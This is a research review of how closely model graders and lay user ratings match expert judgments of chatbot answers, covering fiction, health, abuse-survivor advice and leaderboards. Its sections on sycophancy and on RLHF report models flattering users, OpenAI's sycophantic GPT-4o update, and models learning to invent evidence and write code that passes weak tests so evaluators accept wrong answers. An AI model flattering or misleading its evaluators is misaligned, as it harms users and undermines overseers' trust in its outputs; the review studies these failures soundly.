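The cleanest comparison in the collection uses DICES-350, a set of conversations that both experts and crowd workers had rated for safety. The models agreed with neither group. GPT-4o's kappa was −0.20 with the experts and −0.22 with the crowd workers, and none of the six models with detailed results exceeded 0.01 with either. Agreement was low partly because models often refused to rate sensitive material or answered in the wrong form, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced unusable answers with random ratings. But random ratings pull kappa towards zero, so they cannot explain why GPT-4o's values were clearly negative.

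JUDGE-BENCH therefore broadens the finding from dietetics and mental health but does not make it much more certain. Neither chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons before it answers, nor added examples consistently improved the models' agreement with people.

### Trained and general readers of fiction

There is good evidence that lay people and experts disagree about creative writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers, nearly all from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions and sample passages. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They chose the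 better-written excerpt and, in a separate task, the one closer to the original author's style. The writers never judged their own excerpts.

In a second condition, which covered 30 living authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works before asking for an imitation.

The study reports its results as odds ratios, where a value below 1 favours the human excerpt and a value above 1 favours the AI. These ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them. Each one divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human excerpt, which makes it the square of the ordinary odds. An odds ratio of 0.13 thus corresponds to choosing the AI about 27% of the time. The table gives both figures. (The percentages for the fine-tuned model match the probabilities in the study, and those for prompted models follow from the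 same formula.)

| | Trained readers: odds ratio | AI chosen | General readers: odds ratio | AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Prompted models, style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned model, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Fine-tuned model, style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

With prompted models, experts and lay people disagreed on which side was better in quality. Fine-tuning made both groups favor the AI more and cut the gap between them from about 31 percentage points to 12, though the gap was still statistically significant.

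The trained readers agreed with one another on the quality of prompted excerpts at a kappa of 0.41, and the general readers at 0.08. A single general reader's vote is therefore almost useless for predicting what another general reader would choose, let alone an expert. But the general readers' mild preference for AI prose wasn't only noise, because random choices would have split about 50-50.

Shared taste may have exaggerated the trained readers' preference for human prose, since they were judging work by fellow writers, many from the same kind of programme. They still preferred the AI's prose after fine-tuning.

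A follow-up, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, January 2026), reports the majority vote of three experts or five lay judges on each pair of excerpts. With prompted models, 82.7% of the expert verdicts on quality favoured the human excerpt, compared with 44.0% of the lay verdicts. After fine-tuning, 62.2% of the expert verdicts and 68.9% of the lay verdicts favoured the AI excerpt. The difference between experts and lay judges after fine-tuning was not significant, but there were only 90 pairs, and the larger group of general readers in the earlier study had shown a clear gap. The follow-up used 131 lay judges but the same 28 experts as the earlier study, apparently with the same judgments, so it doesn't independently confirm the expert results.

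The figures from Chakrabarty and Dhillon limit how closely lay verdicts could match expert ones. With prompted models, the shares of expert and lay verdicts favoring the human excerpt differ by 38.7 points, so the two groups can agree on at most about 61% of the pairs, even if the lay judges picked the human excerpt only where the experts did too. A publisher who used general readers to screen prompted AI prose would often choose a text that trained writers consider worse. Neither study had a model grade the excerpts.

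### Model graders and creative writing

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to placing a model grader between lay people and experts. In the study, 26 professional writers read passages closely and judged whether individual expressions were novel (unusual or original) and whether they were pragmatic (fitting their context). One GPT-5 passage described "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is novel but not pragmatic.

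The researchers then asked models to find such expressions. GPT-5, with some examples in its prompt, reached an F1 of 41 out of 100 for novel expressions and 13.5 for non-pragmatic ones. It did much better than random picks, which scored 9.6 and 2.3, but it was still poor at finding expressions that don't fit.

Saakyan and colleagues then tested whether the novel and non-pragmatic expressions GPT-5 found in two passages predicted which one people would prefer. GPT-5 listed both kinds of expression in each passage, and the researchers divided the counts by the passage's length. The expert preferences came from 450 comparisons between imitations by MFA writers and imitations by AI, and the crowd preferences came from 450 user votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

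Experts tended to prefer writing in which GPT-5 counted more novelty (odds ratio 1.88, p = 0.014), and the crowd showed a weaker tendency in the same direction (1.24, p = 0.054). The crowd also tended to prefer writing with fewer non-pragmatic expressions (0.77 for more such expressions, p = 0.020), but expert preference showed no relation to their number (0.95, p = 0.83). Saakyan and colleagues conclude that the novelty scores align with both groups, while the pragmaticality scores align only with the crowd.

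The second half of this conclusion is weakly supported. The p-value of 0.83 implies a wide margin of error, with a plausible odds ratio for experts anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.5. That range includes the crowd's 0.77, so the experts may have disliked the same expressions just as much. The groups also judged different texts, since experts always compared a human passage with an AI passage, while the crowd always compared two AI passages. Human expressions in the study were more likely to count as creative, so GPT-5's novelty score could have predicted the experts' choices partly by picking out the human passage. If anything, the novelty result suggests that GPT-5 was closer to the experts than to the users.

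*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agreement with trained annotators on harder material. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, first appeared in October 2025 and has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of AI-written texts, from poems and fiction to speeches and advertisements. The researchers removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt, and pairs with large differences in length, so that a grader couldn't score well by spotting mistakes. Eleven annotators, who had passed a writing test and received eight hours of training, scored the texts for creativity and craft. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text.

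Fourteen models, given no examples, picked the text that annotators preferred from each pair 53.9% of the time on average, but scores varied widely. Doubao-1.5-Pro, a model from ByteDance, scored 68.7% in English and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese. Guessing on 600 pairs would very rarely produce a score as low as 42%, so o3 must have tended to prefer the texts that annotators rejected. Models designed to reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

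These results show that most of the models were poor substitutes for trained annotators. They don't show that the models sided with lay readers, because Ying and colleagues had no lay group. General readers might have scored even lower on the same pairs, since agreement among general readers was low in the fiction study.

### Do graders repeat the preferences of lay raters in their training data?

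Szymanski and colleagues recruited their lay raters to test the possible explanation that language models acquire lay preferences during training. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices, then adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores more highly. If most of the people comparing outputs are lay people, the language model learns what lay people like. It may then apply the same preferences when it grades a dietary plan without any expert criteria in its prompt.

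If this explanation is right, graders should agree more with lay people than with experts, as GPT-4 did. Instructions that point a grader towards expertise should also raise its agreement with experts and lower its agreement with lay people. The expert persona had both effects, though each was a difference of only one prompt. The empathy study fits too, since a model given a long guide from the experts' own team came closer to the experts than crowd workers did. But that study used a different task and a newer model, so the guide may not be the reason.

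Some evidence also suggests that the source of the training preferences matters. Saakyan and colleagues tested reward models that an earlier project had trained on AI texts paired with versions edited by expert writers. Higher scores from these models predicted that professional writers would call an expression creative (odds ratio 1.30) and, in a separate analysis, pragmatic (1.33). Experts' edits apparently contain useful information about the quality that GPT-5 struggled to judge.

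Other results fit the lay-preference explanation less well. Saakyan and colleagues also fine-tuned several models on part of their own expert annotations, and all of them did worse than large reasoning models that had no such training. This may just mean that the training data was too small, since the main dataset has only 100 passages. On WritingPreferenceBench, four reward models that output a bare score averaged 52.7%, while three that wrote out their reasoning first averaged about 65%. The best of these three reached 81.8% in English, but the other two ranged from 50% to 63% across the two languages. Learning from preferences evidently produces very different graders, and neither lay preferences nor reasoning before scoring, the explanation Ying and colleagues favour, accounts for all of the variation.

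A grader could also resemble lay people for reasons unrelated to RLHF. If it misses a dangerous recommendation, it has to choose on readability, tone and detail, as a lay person does. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) used 17 measurable features of 1,471 stories to model the preferences of 101 people, who fell into two clusters. One cluster, mainly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and richness of language, while the other, mainly experts, cared more about how themes and emotions develop. Each of the five datasets had its own kind of reader, so differences between the datasets could account for part of the split. The paper did not model any AI graders, so whether they would fall into the non-expert cluster is a guess.

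Szymanski and colleagues hypothesize that GPT-4 sides with lay people because it was trained on lay preferences, but they did not examine or vary its training. A direct test would train one copy of a base model on lay people's comparisons and another on experts' comparisons of the same outputs, then have both copies grade new answers that lay people and experts had both rated. Szymanski and colleagues suggest the expert half of this as future work, in which a grader would be trained further on the choices and explanations of their dietitians and psychologists.

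## Why do user ratings miss what experts notice?

A model trained on lay preferences mainly learns the mistakes that many raters make in the same direction, because most random mistakes cancel out in a large training set.

### Users often cannot check the answer

Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a chair before paying for it and a restaurant meal after eating it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't cheaply judge even after using them. One of its examples is removing an appendix, since the patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased.

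Much of the advice people get from chatbots can leave out something important and still seem to work. Most babies with a high fever turn out to have nothing dangerous, so most parents who follow a reply that suggests fluids and light clothing but omits a needed warning will see their baby recover. They then have no reason to change a five-star rating, although the recovery doesn't make the omission less serious. People also tend to rate a reply before they have tried the advice, so even an answer they could have tested, such as a recipe or a spreadsheet formula, gets rated on how it reads.

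Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, studied chatbot advice for people whose partners use technology to spy on, harass or control them. They put questions from earlier research, Reddit and Quora to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots built for survivors of partner violence, Ruth and Aimee. Two researchers from the team, which includes trained advocates who work with survivors, checked 268 answers against trusted sources. They judged 86% of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some way, and the rest perfect.

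The team then recruited 114 crowd workers who had experienced this kind of abuse. Each read five answers to other people's questions and rated how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow. These ratings did not differ significantly between the perfect answers and the others.

This is weak evidence that survivors can't tell the difference. The comparison included only 22 perfect answers, with three or four ratings each, and split them among four chatbots, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Participants also never rated whether an answer was correct, and a person can find a step easy to carry out while doubting that it will work.

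The chatbots recommended a VPN 21 times for problems it can't solve, such as spyware already on the phone. In 49 cases they failed to explain that some spyware remains after a factory reset. A survivor who resets the phone and sees nothing unusual can't tell whether the spyware is gone, so the advice is a credence good, meaning users can't judge its quality even after following it. Aimee had the largest share of unsafe answers (74%, against 54% for GPT-4o), yet participants felt most confident about following its advice. Its lead in confidence over GPT-4o and Claude was small enough to be chance.

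Participants did notice one of the dangers. The experts recorded 80 cases in which an answer should have warned that a change, such as locking the partner out of an account, could provoke the partner. Participants mentioned fear of retaliation 72 times in their comments. Users often know things about their own situation that experts don't. These participants knew about retaliation from living with an abusive partner, but that experience doesn't teach people how spyware works.

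### Lay people look for other things

Even users who could check an answer may not think to check what an expert would. For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2026, preprint October 2024), Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people to write criteria for judging chatbot answers. The lay people had all previously received help from a nutrition professional or a tutor. Five models did the same task. Everyone wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, then added to or revised them after reading three answers.

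The table shows the average number of criteria on some of the nutrition topics, before and after reading the answers.

| Topic | Dietitians | Lay people | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 / 2.0 | 0 / 0 | 1.2 / 0.2 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 / 0.6 | 0 / 0.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Dietary information | 5.0 / 4.2 | 5.4 / 2.4 | 10.0 / 6.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0 / 1.4 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 0.4 / 0.2 |
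| Understandable wording | 0 / 4.2 | 0.6 / 1.8 | 1.2 / 0.4 |

None of the lay people wrote a criterion about whether a diet was safe. In the maths half of the study, none wrote one about correct concepts or correct mathematical language. The models covered all three.

Szymanski and colleagues conclude that experts focus on facts and lay people on usability. But in their own counts, the dietitians wrote more criteria about understandable wording than the lay people did after seeing the answers. Experts seem to know what their clients will misread. One dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term "glycemic index", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet called for an explanation of how refined grains relate to it.

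The models' criteria were also vaguer than the experts'. For a question about weight loss, a dietitian ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting by name. Gemini 1.5 Flash's criterion was that the answer should advise against harmful or unsustainable diets, and a lay person wanted examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar. A grader using Gemini's criterion would at least check for safety, but it would still have to identify which diets are harmful. When one of the answers recommended risky diets, a dietitian added a criterion that excluded paleo and carb cycling, but the models missed the problem.

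With only five people of each kind per field, the exact counts mean little. Writing criteria is also different from rating, since someone who never lists safety as a criterion may still be alarmed by a reckless answer.

Users and experts sometimes agree. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) had 150 lay people and 23 licensed therapists rate answers to 90 questions from an online counselling forum. Each question had one answer from a therapist and one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama, and the raters did not know in advance that any came from a model. Both groups rated the models' answers higher for clarity, support, respect and how well they answered the question. The therapists also found them more professionally acceptable, although only 3 of the 18 comparisons based on therapists' ratings met the paper's strict significance threshold for multiple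 testing.

In the survey, the therapists expressed reservations only when asked about recommending chatbots to patients. About a quarter would recommend one for general information, and 70% were "extremely unlikely" to recommend one for the kind of advice given in therapy sessions.

The study's design made the two groups more likely to agree. Most of the questions were about how an answer communicates, which lay people can judge, and the researchers had checked that none of the answers contained harmful content. That removed the faults that experts are most likely to notice and lay people are most likely to miss. The results are consistent with the idea that the two groups disagree more about substance than about tone, but the study can't test that idea.

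### Ratings depend on what users expected

Users also judge a system against what they have heard about it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 162 crowd workers to one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. Each participant first saw a page describing the model they were supposedly about to use, with its release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of them. Another third read about a stronger model than the one they got, such as GPT-5 when they were using GPT-3.5, and the rest read about a weaker one. Everyone then used their assigned model to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

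Before the tasks, participants who had read about a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, against 4.79 for those who had read about a weaker one. Using the model brought the two groups closer together, but Morabito and colleagues report that the gap did not close completely. (Their main text gives no significance test for the gap that remained.)

They also asked what changed people's minds about a model. GPT-5 scored each participant's finished work against a rubric. The scores depended on which model the participant had really used, not on the description, but they did not predict how much the participant's impression changed (standardised coefficients of −0.01 for usefulness and ease of use, and 0.11 for intelligence). Whether the model had met the participant's expectations was a strong predictor, with coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50.

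The claim that quality made no difference depends on how well GPT-5 measured quality. Five members of the research lab scored 54 submissions per task using the same rubric, with three members assigned to each task. None of the three tasks had specialist raters, so this check compared GPT-5 with lay people. Averaged over the tasks, GPT-5's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.301, and the humans' scores correlated with one another at 0.298. Morabito and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-5 did about as well as a grader could.

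As in the empathy study, the model had the easier comparison because it was compared with the raters' average. The overall figure also doesn't show how much the correlation varied between tasks. It was 0.575 for the pictures, where there was a target image to match, but only 0.171 for the messages and 0.156 for the acronyms.

Noisy quality scores make it harder to detect a real effect of quality. If GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, a true coefficient of 0.35 would show up as about 0.1. The scores contained some signal, because they separated stronger models from weaker ones. But the experiment provides much better evidence that descriptions influence ratings than that quality has no influence.

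People using an ordinary product know which company's model they are rating and have often read about it. Researchers usually hide the model's identity from experts, so some of the disagreement between user ratings and expert reviews may come from users knowing whose model it is. Hiding the model's name from users would remove much of this effect, at least when they can't recognise the model from its style.

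### Generosity, confidence and length

Most users give high scores. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers chat about anything they liked with one of six models, without telling them which. A model then interviewed the workers and asked for a rating. The average across 1,206 usable sessions was 4.58 out of 5. A second model scored what people said in the interviews from 1 (bad) to 3 (good), and their general opinions averaged 1.97, about the middle of the scale.

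The two measures also ranked the chatbots differently. Llama had the highest rating (4.71) but the second-lowest score for general opinions (1.80), while DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rating (4.38) but the second-highest opinion score (2.06). The interview scores aren't necessarily more accurate, since the interviewer asked what could be better, which invites complaints. But the same people evidently gave quite different impressions depending on how the researchers asked.

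When raters give nearly every reply a 4 or a 5, their scores can barely separate a good reply from a dangerous one. Generosity would do little damage if it raised every score equally, because a developer could subtract the excess. The crowd workers in the empathy study seemed to be partly generous in this way.

A confident tone can also hide errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) varied how assertive outputs sounded and found that assertiveness distorted crowd workers' judgments of factual errors. The workers trusted assertive outputs more. Checking each claim would have protected them, but that takes time and often knowledge that lay raters lack.

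The evidence on length is more mixed. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer, even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. Yet the participants in Liu and colleagues' interviews often complained that the chatbots talked too much. The abuse survivors made 71 comments describing answers as overwhelming, 41 of them about Ruth, a chatbot that opened every reply with a standard preamble. Length probably makes an answer more convincing until it becomes tiresome to read. Users who mark down very long answers may still trust moderately long ones too much.

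### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared replies that took the user's side in a personal conflict with replies that did not. They ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. People who got the sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the replies higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again.

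Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar preference in political conversations, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Participants enjoyed chatbots that agreed with them more than ones that challenged them, and they considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones biased. A survey asking users to report bias would therefore have pointed the developer towards more flattery.

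Neither study had experts rate the same replies, so neither measures a gap between users and experts. A counsellor would probably object to a reply that leaves someone less willing to apologise, but some of the participants may have been right about their conflicts. Questions with a correct answer avoid this difficulty. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people sometimes preferred a well-written reply that confirmed their misconception to one that corrected it. Reward models sometimes made the same choice, so replacing users with a model doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

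### What happens when developers train on these ratings

A rating that misses a fault does more damage when a developer uses it for training. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the failure.

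According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse because it can favour agreeable replies. Since several things changed at once, this is a plausible explanation rather than a measurement of the ratings' effect.

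Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went with the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. None of its standard pre-release tests measured sycophancy, so the automated evaluations missed it too. The experts did better than the users or the automated evaluations, although their objection was too vague to stop the release.

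An earlier experiment isolated the effect of training more cleanly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on reading-comprehension and programming tasks, with rewards that stood in for a human evaluator's approval. They then gave human evaluators three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted by 24 percentage points in reading comprehension and 18 in programming.

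The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run. Wen and colleagues had not asked for this behavior. The models learned it because convincing answers earned the reward whether or not they were correct.

These were small models from several years ago, and the evaluators had limited time. But ordinary users are usually in a worse position to judge, because they rarely spend ten minutes checking an answer and don't have the passage that contains the solution. If a developer trains a model on user ratings for long enough, those ratings become a less accurate measure of its quality, because the remaining errors are increasingly the ones users can't see.

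### Can pooled votes make up for poor single ratings?

The best defence of user ratings is that pooling many weak judgments can produce a reliable ranking. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena pool very large numbers of votes. Suppose experts consider system A better than system B, and each voter independently has a 55% chance of picking A. A single vote is only slightly better than a coin flip, but the majority of 1,000 votes will favour A more than 99% of the time.

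The calculation works only if each voter is more likely than not to pick the better answer. If B's flattery lowers each voter's chance of picking A to 48%, collecting more votes makes the wrong result more likely. The majority of 1,000 votes will favour A only about 10% of the time, and the majority of 10,000 almost never will. Both outcomes occurred in the translation study by Freitag and colleagues, where pooled crowd ratings ranked the English-to-German systems much as professionals did, but not the Chinese-to-English ones.

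There is some direct evidence that voters on Chatbot Arena usually prefer the same responses as experts. In *Chatbot Arena*, a later study of the site, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked experts to judge a sample of comparisons that users had already voted on, checking facts with a search engine. The voters agreed with the experts in 72% to 83% of cases, and the experts agreed with one another in 79% to 90%. GPT-4 judged the same comparisons and agreed with the experts about as often as the voters did.

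This is one of the few results that compare real users and a model grader with experts, and neither clearly agreed with the experts more. It may overstate how well both methods match expert judgment. The sample compared GPT-4 Turbo with two much weaker models, so the better answer was often obvious, and the questions were whatever visitors asked. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, which is the kind of failure that matters most in specialist work.

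Voters also share a preference for certain styles. In a 2024 post called *Does Style Matter?*, the leaderboard's operators estimated how much length and formatting contributed to a win and recalculated the ranking without them. GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjustment is imperfect because extra length sometimes makes an answer better, but it shows that pooling a huge number of votes had not removed the preference for style.

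Morabito and colleagues argue that leaderboard votes also partly measure expectations. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because participants were told which model they were supposedly using, while the leaderboard hides the names until after the vote. Reputation should therefore influence leaderboard votes less than it influences thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a branded app.

Other weaknesses come from how companies use the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. It counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Because every score is partly luck, the best of 27 will overstate a model's quality even if every voter is an expert. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

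The order at the very top is also fragile. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes was enough to put a different model in first place. The MT-Bench ranking was more robust, which they think is probably because its labellers were more expert and its questions were carefully written. Rankings based on model graders were not consistently more robust than those based on crowd votes.

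This fragility mostly affects models that are nearly tied, so it isn't a reason to distrust a wide gap. Pooled votes are a reasonable way to choose between chatbots of clearly unequal quality for everyday questions. They are much less useful to a hospital, because few votes concern medical questions and most voters couldn't have spotted a missing warning. A leaderboard score also averages over many conversations, so the hospital can't use it to identify replies a physician would reject.

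## How closely do model graders match doctors and therapists?

A hospital could have a model grade every reply to catch the bad ones, but how well this works depends on what the model has to judge. Model graders come close to clinicians when they check a reply for something specific or compare it with a known answer. They do much worse when they rank answers that are all fairly good, or when they have to notice unsafe advice on their own.

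### Rubric grading in HealthBench

HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) contains 5,000 health conversations, each with a physician-written rubric. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points if it describes something desirable, or as low as −10 if it describes an error or a danger. A model grader (originally GPT-4.1) checks the chatbot's final reply against each criterion separately. A program then adds up the points for the criteria the reply met and divides the total by the highest possible score.

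Suppose the rubric for the question about the feverish baby gives 10 points for advising emergency care for infants under three months and 5 for recommending fluids. A reply that only recommends fluids earns 5 of 15 points, or 33%. If the grader wrongly credits it with the emergency advice, it scores 100%.

OpenAI had physicians make the same true-or-false decisions as its grader, GPT-4.1. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that the grader reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians, while the physicians' agreement with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the benchmark's themes. By this measure, GPT-4.1 agreed with a physician about as well as another physician would.

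The check covers only part of the benchmark, though. The physicians' 60,896 verdicts concern 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. Physicians wrote most of HealthBench's criteria for a single conversation each, and the grader may do better or worse on those.

### How much does physician disagreement limit the score?

Borgohain and Mariathas count each combination of a reply and a criterion as one case. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and 94% of cases had exactly two physicians. When two physicians disagree, any verdict from the grader matches one and contradicts the other, so even a perfect grader can't reach a macro-F1 of 1. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the 0.709 score mostly reflects this limit rather than the model's weaknesses.

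The paper's own figures suggest that the limit is quite a bit higher. Physicians answered "met" in 77% of their verdicts. If every case had two physicians, both would say "met" in about 66 of 100 cases and "not met" in about 12, and they would disagree in about 22. A grader that got all the unanimous cases right and answered "not met" whenever the physicians disagreed would have an F1 of 0.92 for "met" and 0.80 for "not met", or a macro-F1 of about 0.86. On the same assumptions, two physicians scored against each other would reach only about 0.68. GPT-4.1 therefore scored slightly higher than a second physician would, and well below the best possible grader.

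Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. The criterion being judged accounted for 15.8%, and the other 81.8% was unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas treat this remainder as mainly disagreement over individual cases. That overstates the disagreement, because their statistical model has no term for the reply. Part of the remainder is there because some replies met a criterion that others failed.

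Physicians disagreed more often when a conversation lacked information than when the medicine itself was unsettled. Physicians had separately tagged conversations for both kinds of uncertainty. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine was unsettled and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. The fever question belongs in the first group because the parent never gives the baby's age. Benchmark designers could remove some disagreement by supplying such facts, but probably not much, since the tags explained only about 3% of the variation.

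### Newer graders and a Japanese version

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts 79 HealthBench patient conversations and their rubrics to Japan's healthcare system. Two physicians judged a reply to each conversation, and a review group settled their disagreements. The team tested nine configurations of newer graders against the 997 final verdicts. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.795 for GPT-6.1-Sol to 0.851 for Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model run with its reasoning mode off. Macro-F1 between the two physicians was 0.756.

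All nine graders scored higher than the physicians, but they had the easier comparison. Hisada and colleagues compared the graders with the settled verdicts, and the physicians' original verdicts with each other. Against the settled verdicts, the two sets of physician judgments score 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any grader. This comparison unfairly favors the physicians, because their own judgments helped determine the settled verdicts. The best graders were therefore somewhere near the level of a physician.

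Results were less favourable in a small English check on 52 conversations with public HealthBench verdicts. The team's English-language graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against individual physicians, while physicians scored 0.728 against one another. The sample is too small and too different from the full dataset to compare these scores with GPT-4.1's 0.709, but they give no sign that newer models have solved the problem of matching physicians' verdicts.

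The Japanese study also shows that a grader can apply a rubric correctly and still give a score that a local doctor would reject. One conversation about chest pain came from Brazil, and a direct translation of its rubric still required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the models' 54 replies got the points for telling the user to call an ambulance. When the criterion instead required 119, the Japanese number, 48 of the same replies got them.

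Some of the original criteria also contradict one another. In a conversation about postpartum depression, the rubric gives 7 points for suggesting that the user might split or skip doses of her antidepressant, but deducts 10 for recommending such changes without telling her to consult her psychiatrist first. A grader's agreement with physicians on whether a reply meets these criteria doesn't show whether the final score makes medical sense.

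### Two narrow successes

The highest agreement in this group of studies comes from the Mayo Clinic, where surgical patients asked a virtual assistant called AIVA questions. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026), physicians classified 1,285 exchanges with 112 patients. Two physicians reviewed each exchange and resolved any disagreement, with help from a third if necessary.

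The grader was prompted to follow the same decision tree as the physicians. It first decided whether the question was within AIVA's scope, which included fasting, medication and recovery but not insurance. If the question was in scope, the grader judged whether the answer was accurate, safe and complete. If it wasn't, the grader judged whether AIVA had properly declined to answer. The grader also received the passages of approved guidance that AIVA had retrieved, and had access to a separate clinical knowledge base.

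The grader and the physicians chose the same label, out of four, in 93.1% of the exchanges (kappa 0.852). With the labels reduced to "correct" and "incorrect", the grader passed 35 of the 357 responses that the physicians considered incorrect, or about one in ten. It also rejected 50 of the 928 responses that the physicians had accepted. In half of these 50, it marked the response down because AIVA had given relevant information without directly answering the patient's question.

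This is a strong result for a system that monitors one chatbot. It doesn't show that the grader has a surgeon's judgment, because some of the failures needed no medical knowledge to spot. The physicians' rules also counted it as a failure if AIVA had no answer to a question it was supposed to cover, and Collaco and colleagues don't separate these failures from medical mistakes. They used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for both AIVA and the grader, so the two may share blind spots. They also didn't adjust their margins of error for patients who contributed many exchanges.

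The second success comes from ophthalmology. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) collected 400 questions about eye conditions from YouTube comments and had four models answer each one under four sets of instructions. An ophthalmologist wrote a reference answer to each question, and a language model polished the text. Two models then graded the 6,400 replies against the reference answers, and a third broke ties. To check the grading, the ophthalmologist and a resident rated 640 of the replies.

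| Agreement (kappa) | Accuracy | Completeness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model graders with ophthalmologist | 0.788 | 0.436 | 0.791 |
| Model graders with resident | 0.745 | 0.471 | 0.736 |
| Ophthalmologist with resident | 0.664 | 0.572 | 0.650 |

The graders agreed with each doctor more than the doctors agreed with each other on accuracy and empathy, but less on completeness. The ophthalmologist had written the reference answers, which helped the graders match his views on accuracy. But the graders also agreed closely with the resident, so this can't be the whole explanation.

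The kappa of 0.788 for accuracy is higher than a developer should expect from a random batch of replies, because of how Bulla and colleagues chose their sample. The graders had marked about 95% of the full set accurate, but the sample deliberately included many replies they had marked inaccurate, so that about half had each verdict. If the ophthalmologist disagreed with the graders in roughly 10% of cases in each half, the same rate of disagreement would give a kappa of only about 0.4 on the full set. The true figure depends on how the disagreements split between the halves.

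In this study, a reply counted as accurate if it contained nothing clinically wrong and didn't contradict the reference answer, even if it left something out. It counted as complete if it addressed every medical question the user explicitly asked. The fever reply from the start of this report could meet both definitions, because it says nothing false and the parent never asks whether the baby's age matters. The study therefore provides good evidence about how well model graders find false statements, but little about how well they find missing warnings.

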